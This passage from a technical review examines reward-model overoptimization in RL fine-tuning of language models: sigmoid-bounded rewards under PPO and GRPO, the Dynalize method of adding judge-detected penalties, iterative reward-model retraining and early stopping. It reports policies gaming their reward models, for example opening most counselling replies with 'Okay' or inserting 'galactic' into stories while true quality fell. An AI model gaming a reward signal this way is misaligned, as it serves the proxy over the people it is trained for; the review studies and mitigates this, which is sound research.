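PPO implementations, including Fu and colleagues', also normalize advantages, but only after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. The sigmoid therefore weakens the score relative to the penalty. With reverse KL and a coefficient of 0.005, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the answer scored 5.3 over the one scored 5.0 by about 10²⁶ with raw scores, but by only 1.4 with PAR. In GRPO, the penalty is outside the normalization, so the gap between these two answers' advantages is 2.68 with or without the sigmoid, and the sigmoid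 doesn't weaken the score relative to the penalty.

Min–max scaling, the second-best method in the PPO comparison, subtracts one number from the reward and divides by another. If both numbers are the same for every answer in a group, GRPO's normalization cancels them exactly and the scaling would have no effect. A fixed hard ceiling still has an effect, because when every answer in a group is above it, they all tie and get advantages of zero. However, a group with three answers at the ceiling and one 0.1 points below it still produces a full-size update.

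Adding a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero can also unintentionally restore part of PAR's ceiling. Fu and colleagues add such a constant but don't give its value. A constant of 10⁻⁴ would shrink the advantages by 13% for leads of 5.0 to 5.3 and by 96% for leads of 10.0 to 10.3. A constant of 10⁻⁶ would shrink them by only 19% for leads of 10.0 to 10.3.

A bounded transform also helps combine several reward models, and normalization preserves this benefit. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. The two answers' raw scores have the same sum, so GRPO would give both the same advantage. The sum of log-sigmoids is 0.6 higher for the balanced answer, so GRPO would give that answer a higher advantage.

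### GRPO runs with and without the sigmoid

Fu and colleagues also tested PAR with three reinforcement learning algorithms on the four base models described earlier. The table gives the final win rates against the starting model for the runs that show the contrast most clearly.

| Algorithm and base model | Raw scores | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, Gemma2-2B | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| PPO, Llama3.1-8B | Collapsed | Above 0.6 |
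| GRPO, Llama3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Under GRPO, PAR reduced overoptimization on Llama but didn't prevent it, since the proxy reward still rose while the win rate fell. On Gemma2-9B, both GRPO runs declined mildly over the same period of training, and on Gemma2-2B both were stable. With 256 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 4 points, so the 10-point gain on Llama is probably more than sampling error in the test, though it comes from one pair of runs. The 3-point loss on Qwen could easily be chance.

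In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used PAR as a baseline for a different method. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on HH-RLHF, sampling eight answers per prompt, and had another language model score the results from 0 to 1. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, PAR scored 0.849 and plain GRPO scored 0.835. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.876 and 0.867.

These gains are unlikely to come from the ceiling. The reward model's average score was 0.05 before training and about 0.08 afterward, and a sigmoid is nearly linear over such a narrow range. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, GRPO's advantages would be nearly identical with and without PAR. Their mathematics runs show roughly how much such results vary by chance. With right-or-wrong rewards, any increasing transform gives the same advantages after division by σ (apart from the effect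 of the small constant), yet PAR scored 0.5 points lower than plain GRPO on one model and 0.2 points higher on the other.

In the chat runs where answers roughly doubled in length, Li and colleagues trained on a sigmoid of each answer's score minus a reference answer's score. The sigmoid didn't stop the growth. It may have slowed it, but they had no run on raw scores for comparison. Fu and colleagues' results don't show that PAR controls length either, because their code also applies a length penalty, subtracting 0.01 points per unit of length beyond 300 before any transform.

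### Critic stability or a weaker pull?

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit mainly to the critic, since bounded rewards are easier to predict. Their theorem limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the discount factor they report (γ = 0.999). A simpler and stronger argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

The calculations above suggest another cause, that the sigmoid reduces the influence of high scores relative to the KL penalty and to other prompts. Either explanation would make PAR less useful in GRPO, which has no critic and divides by σ. The existing PPO runs don't distinguish between them. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation also keeps the critic's targets moderate, but that run still overoptimized, which counts somewhat against the critic explanation. Min–max scaling worked, but it divides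 by the full range of scores, which is usually several standard deviations, so it makes the KL penalty several times stronger relative to the reward than dividing by the standard deviation does. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped.

Dr. GRPO could separate the two explanations because it has no critic and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. One test would train GRPO and Dr. GRPO on both raw and sigmoid scores, with KL coefficients adjusted so that the runs reach similar divergences. PAR should help neither algorithm if it works only by stabilizing the critic, but it should help Dr. GRPO much more than GRPO if it works by reducing the incentive to raise already high scores. A second test would use PPO and multiply both the scores and the KL coefficient by 0.1. The critic would then predict smaller values, but the trade-off between score and divergence would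 stay the same. If this prevented collapse as effectively as the sigmoid does, stabilizing the critic would be the better explanation.

The gain on Llama under GRPO suggests that critic stability isn't the only reason bounded transforms help. Compressing groups with widely spread scores could explain the gain, since Llama's GRPO run drifted far enough for some answers to score well above the rest. Fu and colleagues don't report scores within groups, so this is a guess.

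### Bounded scores without the division

Removing the division lets the ceiling affect the whole run again. In the last column of the table of advantages, the group centered on the reference has about 370 times the spread of the group with leads of 5.0 to 5.3, compared with 10 times for raw scores. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy hasn't yet beaten the reference. If every prompt reached the flat part, AdamW would scale the shrinking updates back up, but a KL penalty would not shrink with the rewards, so it would increasingly hold the policy back.

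Using the sigmoid transform with Dr. GRPO requires some retuning. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a KL coefficient chosen for raw scores becomes at least four times as strong relative to the reward. The sigmoid is also nearly flat far below the reference, so the prompts on which the policy does worst would contribute little to the update. The log-sigmoid has a slope close to 1 there, so it suits Dr. GRPO better on hard prompts.

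Even the sigmoid flattens only after the reward model's predictions stop matching the judge. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, the predicted probability of beating the reference matched the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference's. At that point, the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

No published experiment appears to have compared raw and bounded preference scores under Dr. GRPO or RLOO. The closest controlled test is in *AlphaBet* (2026), which trained a language model to forecast events. It used two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, the Brier score, which is bounded and based on squared error, and the log score, which has no limit on its penalty for a bad forecast. Under both rules, dividing by σ made the probabilities progressively worse and typically too extreme, although the model's top choice was right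 about as often. A bounded reward therefore didn't prevent this distortion. But real outcomes determined these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a bounded preference score would behave.

*Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a run that combined Dr. GRPO with a bounded score, a language-model judge's ratings scaled to a maximum of 1. The paper doesn't compare this score with an unbounded reward, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by only about 1 percentage point. The run also skipped any group in which every answer had an overall rating above 90 out of 100. That rule would work in standard GRPO too. A developer using PAR could skip groups in which every answer is well above the reference, so that dividing by σ doesn't turn their tiny reward differences into full-size advantages.

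## Can the reward be corrected while training continues?

Length terms, ranks and sigmoids change the reward by rules that the developer fixes before the run starts. If the policy later finds an exploit that the rules don't cover, training keeps reinforcing it. Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize, a method that looks for exploits during the run and adds penalties for them to the reward.

### Two runs on the reward model alone

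The experiments trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released chat model with 35 billion parameters, on two tasks: writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing a short story. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Two benchmarks estimated true quality. In MindEval, the policy talks to a simulated patient for ten turns, and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For fiction, a judge model grades 96 stories to produce a score out of 100.

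When the reward model was the only signal, its score kept rising in both tasks. But the MindEval score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the writing score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. Leaving out the division by σ therefore didn't prevent overoptimization, and it hadn't in Ono and colleagues' summarization runs either.

The policies had become repetitive. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one conversation, a patient mentioned meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream together. The policy praised how the patient had framed this, asked what the wife was like "on that first date", and offered a choice of two other topics.

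An "Okay" does harm only when the model uses it everywhere. The score on MindEval's criterion for natural, untemplated replies fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. Scores on the other four criteria fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points each, so this criterion accounts for about half of the total decline.

Repetition also spread to the reasoning the policy wrote before its answer, although the reward model scored only the answer. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that rewarded patterns carry over because the reasoning is part of the context for the answer. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. GRPO normally applies an answer's advantage to every token the policy wrote, including the reasoning.

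### How the penalties work

Dynalize repeats the following cycle during training.

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 answers from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups. The input includes each answer's score and whether it was above or below the group's mean.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws that the higher-scoring answers have and the lower-scoring ones lack. It describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single answer. A flaw counts only if it appears in at least two groups.
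3. A second pass discards any flaw that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty then joins the active list.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training answer against the whole list at once.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it, and it can return later.

The reward for an answer with score r is then

reward = r − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

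The first three steps run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them. The reward model still has more influence when answers differ clearly in score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with one flaw still earns more than a clean answer if the reward model gives it more than a 62% chance of being preferred. For an answer with four flaws, the threshold is 88%.

Timing matters because a penalty cancels out when every answer in a group triggers it. If 60% of a group's answers share a flaw, the penalty adds 0.3 to the advantage of each clean answer and takes 0.2 from each flawed one. But when 95% of a policy's answers have the flaw, 44% of groups of 16 contain no clean answer, and at 99%, 85% of groups contain none. GLM 5.2 would also struggle to find such a common flaw, because it compares high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and nearly all of them would have it.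 Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can't act before a behaviour appears, but it should probably act soon afterwards, while many groups still contain clean answers.

The penalty weight of 0.5 would need rethinking in standard GRPO, which divides advantages by σ. Suppose 16 answers have almost the same score and one of them triggers a penalty. That answer's advantage is about −0.47 without the division and about −3.87 with it, so a mistaken penalty from the judge would lower an answer's advantage far more in a near-tie group than in other groups.

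### What the penalties achieved

| Measure | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Counselling reward model score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Writing reward model score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the proxy reward, but they seem to have done more than slow training, because quality peaked higher with them. Slower progress along the same curve would only have delayed the same peak. Even with the penalties, quality later fell from its best checkpoint by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in writing, although some of that drop may be noise.

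In counselling, the list eventually included 20 penalties, for habits such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length. "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until the list included a penalty that covered it. The most common habits became much rarer but never disappeared. Some of the less common ones disappeared within a few steps.

At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits. These replies averaged more than four habits each, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with penalties. The comparison slightly favors Dynalize, because the same judge model had applied the same criteria during training. The instructions to GLM 5.2 also listed stacked questions, formulaic openers and inflated length as typical exploits, so it didn't identify those three entirely on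 its own.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and graded both benchmarks, so its grades could have favoured the penalized policies. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. The penalized policies' lead late in training was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. This mostly rules out grader bias as the explanation for the counselling lead, but only GLM 5.2 graded the writing benchmark.

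The penalized habits may not be flaws. Five of the 20 penalties discourage explaining a symptom or technique that the patient didn't ask about. The reward model learned from psychologists' preferences, and some psychologists may have valued those explanations. A language model classified them as padding, and language models then graded the result. Psychologists would have to compare the two policies' replies to settle this. The five penalties also overlap despite the check for duplicates. If three of them were active at once, an answer could lose 1.5 points for a single explanation.

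The method's main compute overhead is the judge, a model the same size as the policy, which checked 512 answers per step, or about 102,000 over a full run. GLM 5.2 read samples only about 40 times. Baldo and colleagues tested one task at a time, so it's unclear how well the method would find exploits in a run that mixes many kinds of prompt. A run that used the finished list of penalties from the first step onward would show how much of the benefit comes from updating the list during training.

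### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Training on whole conversations might have discouraged repetition, because a reward model given the earlier replies could mark down a fourth that began with "Okay" like the previous three. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged their scores. When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With penalties added, some of them the same as in the single-reply run, the MindEval score stayed high. The reward model's training data probably contained few conversations with this kind of repetition, so it may never have learned to mark it down.

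They also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers written during training and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The preferred answer in each new pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old model. The rejected one answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. A policy trained on the new reward model still overoptimized, and adding penalties again gave better results. Accuracy on test comparisons was 78.48% for the old reward model and 78.61% for the new one, so this measure would not have predicted the overoptimization.

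Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits once the old ones are gone. They describe the penalties from this run as mostly different, but at least six of the 15 are for habits also seen in the first run, including stacked questions, menus of options and restating what the patient said. Others are new, such as one-word sign-offs like "Night." The retraining seems to have left some old biases in place as well as exposing new ones. How they chose the pairs may be partly responsible. The old reward model already scored every preferred answer highly, so the new data couldn't correct any bias missing from the list of penalties.

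### Retraining between rounds

Fresh preference labels can correct errors that nobody has identified. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, proposes a similar, iterative method. After each round of training, the policy writes new answers, and the reward model continues training on them, mixed with 10% of older data. The current policy then becomes the reference model for the next round.

DeepSeekMath retrained its reward model over two rounds of GRPO on mathematics, and accuracy improved, mostly in the first round. New labels were easy to produce because a rule checked whether the answers were correct. A preference model would need new judgments from people or another language model after every round. The experiment didn't measure overoptimization, so it's weak evidence that retraining prevents it.

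*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) directly tested whether the reward can be corrected during training, but with PPO instead of GRPO. A 410-million-parameter policy was trained for four rounds of 6,000 steps. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from those labels.

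In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences if each round had restarted from the original supervised model. Gains were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The best results came from training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the pool holds four times as many comparisons by the last round. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data. Comparisons between the current policy's answers are evidently more useful than the same number of comparisons between the starting model's answers.

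Policies that restarted each round from the supervised model did best. Those that continued from the previous round struggled to recover after overoptimizing, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better than continuing, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

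This is a reason for caution about iterative GRPO, which continues training the current policy and also uses it as the new reference model. If the policy has already learned to open every reply with "Okay", the KL penalty in the next round would penalize it for stopping. The mathematics runs may have avoided such problems because their labels were based on correctness. With preference labels, restarting from the supervised model looks safer, although nobody appears to have compared the two approaches under GRPO.

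Restarting discards the previous round's policy training. In Wolf and colleagues' small setup, four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus another 18 hours for the gold model to score the results. Dynalize avoids both the new labels and the restart, but it corrects only errors that a language model can detect and describe.

### Using the preference reward briefly

DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training, which limits how long the policy can exploit them. The evidence for this choice is in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which plots a run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model. The reward rises while the share of Codeforces programming problems solved at the first attempt falls, on an axis that runs from 28% to 36%.

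The supplement presents this as reward hacking caused by biases in the reward model. That's plausible, but the policy may instead have lost a skill that the run didn't reward. A drop in human ratings of general chat would be better evidence that the policy had exploited the reward model. Alongside the preference rewards, the final training of *DeepSeek-R1* kept rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, which should have protected those skills in either case.

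The 400-step figure doesn't transfer to other runs. Each step in the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 answers, and the second stage kept most of those settings. Baldo and colleagues also used 512 answers per step, with a learning rate a third of DeepSeek's, and quality in both of their tasks was falling before step 200. A developer who copied DeepSeek's number could therefore train well past the point where quality peaks.

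### Stopping when the reward flattens

Fu and colleagues recommend using the reward curve, which every run already records, to decide when to stop PPO training with their sigmoid reward. In their runs, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so stopping there gave a good policy without repeated benchmark tests.

But a sigmoid levels off whenever answers score well above the reference, whether or not they're good. If the reward model's errors begin to dominate before that point, the plateau comes too late to be a useful signal. Runs on raw scores, where the signal is most needed, may never plateau, because their reward can keep rising while quality falls.

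Falling quality is a more direct signal. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing service that runs many training jobs. The service stops any job whose benchmark score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. This rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss flattened caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%.

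These results depend on how Zhang and colleagues designed the simulation. They made the benchmark score peak and then fall in 60% of the runs trained on human feedback, and they made the loss flatten at about the same point in good and bad runs, so a rule based on the loss could hardly have distinguished them. The simulation does show that frequent testing saves more computation. Testing after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

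Real benchmark scores are noisy, so two falls in a row can easily happen by chance. If quality stays constant and each test has independent random error, any three tests in a row have a 1 in 6 chance of showing two falls. Over ten tests, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Stopping after two falls does no harm if quality has levelled off, but it would cut short a run that is still improving slowly. Testing each checkpoint on more prompts would reduce this risk.

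*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic stopping algorithm that gives up some true reward by stopping early. The potential gain from early stopping was larger in the experiments where overoptimization was worse.

Baldo and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much early stopping helps. In counselling, the final checkpoint without penalties scored 0.32 points below the best one without penalties and 0.43 points below the final one with penalties. In writing, the gaps were 4.1 and 5.7 points. Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore have captured nearly three-quarters of Dynalize's gain at the end of training, without a judge checking every answer. This overstates the benefit of stopping, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck. A developer could combine the two methods, since the runs with penalties also scored best before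 the end of training.
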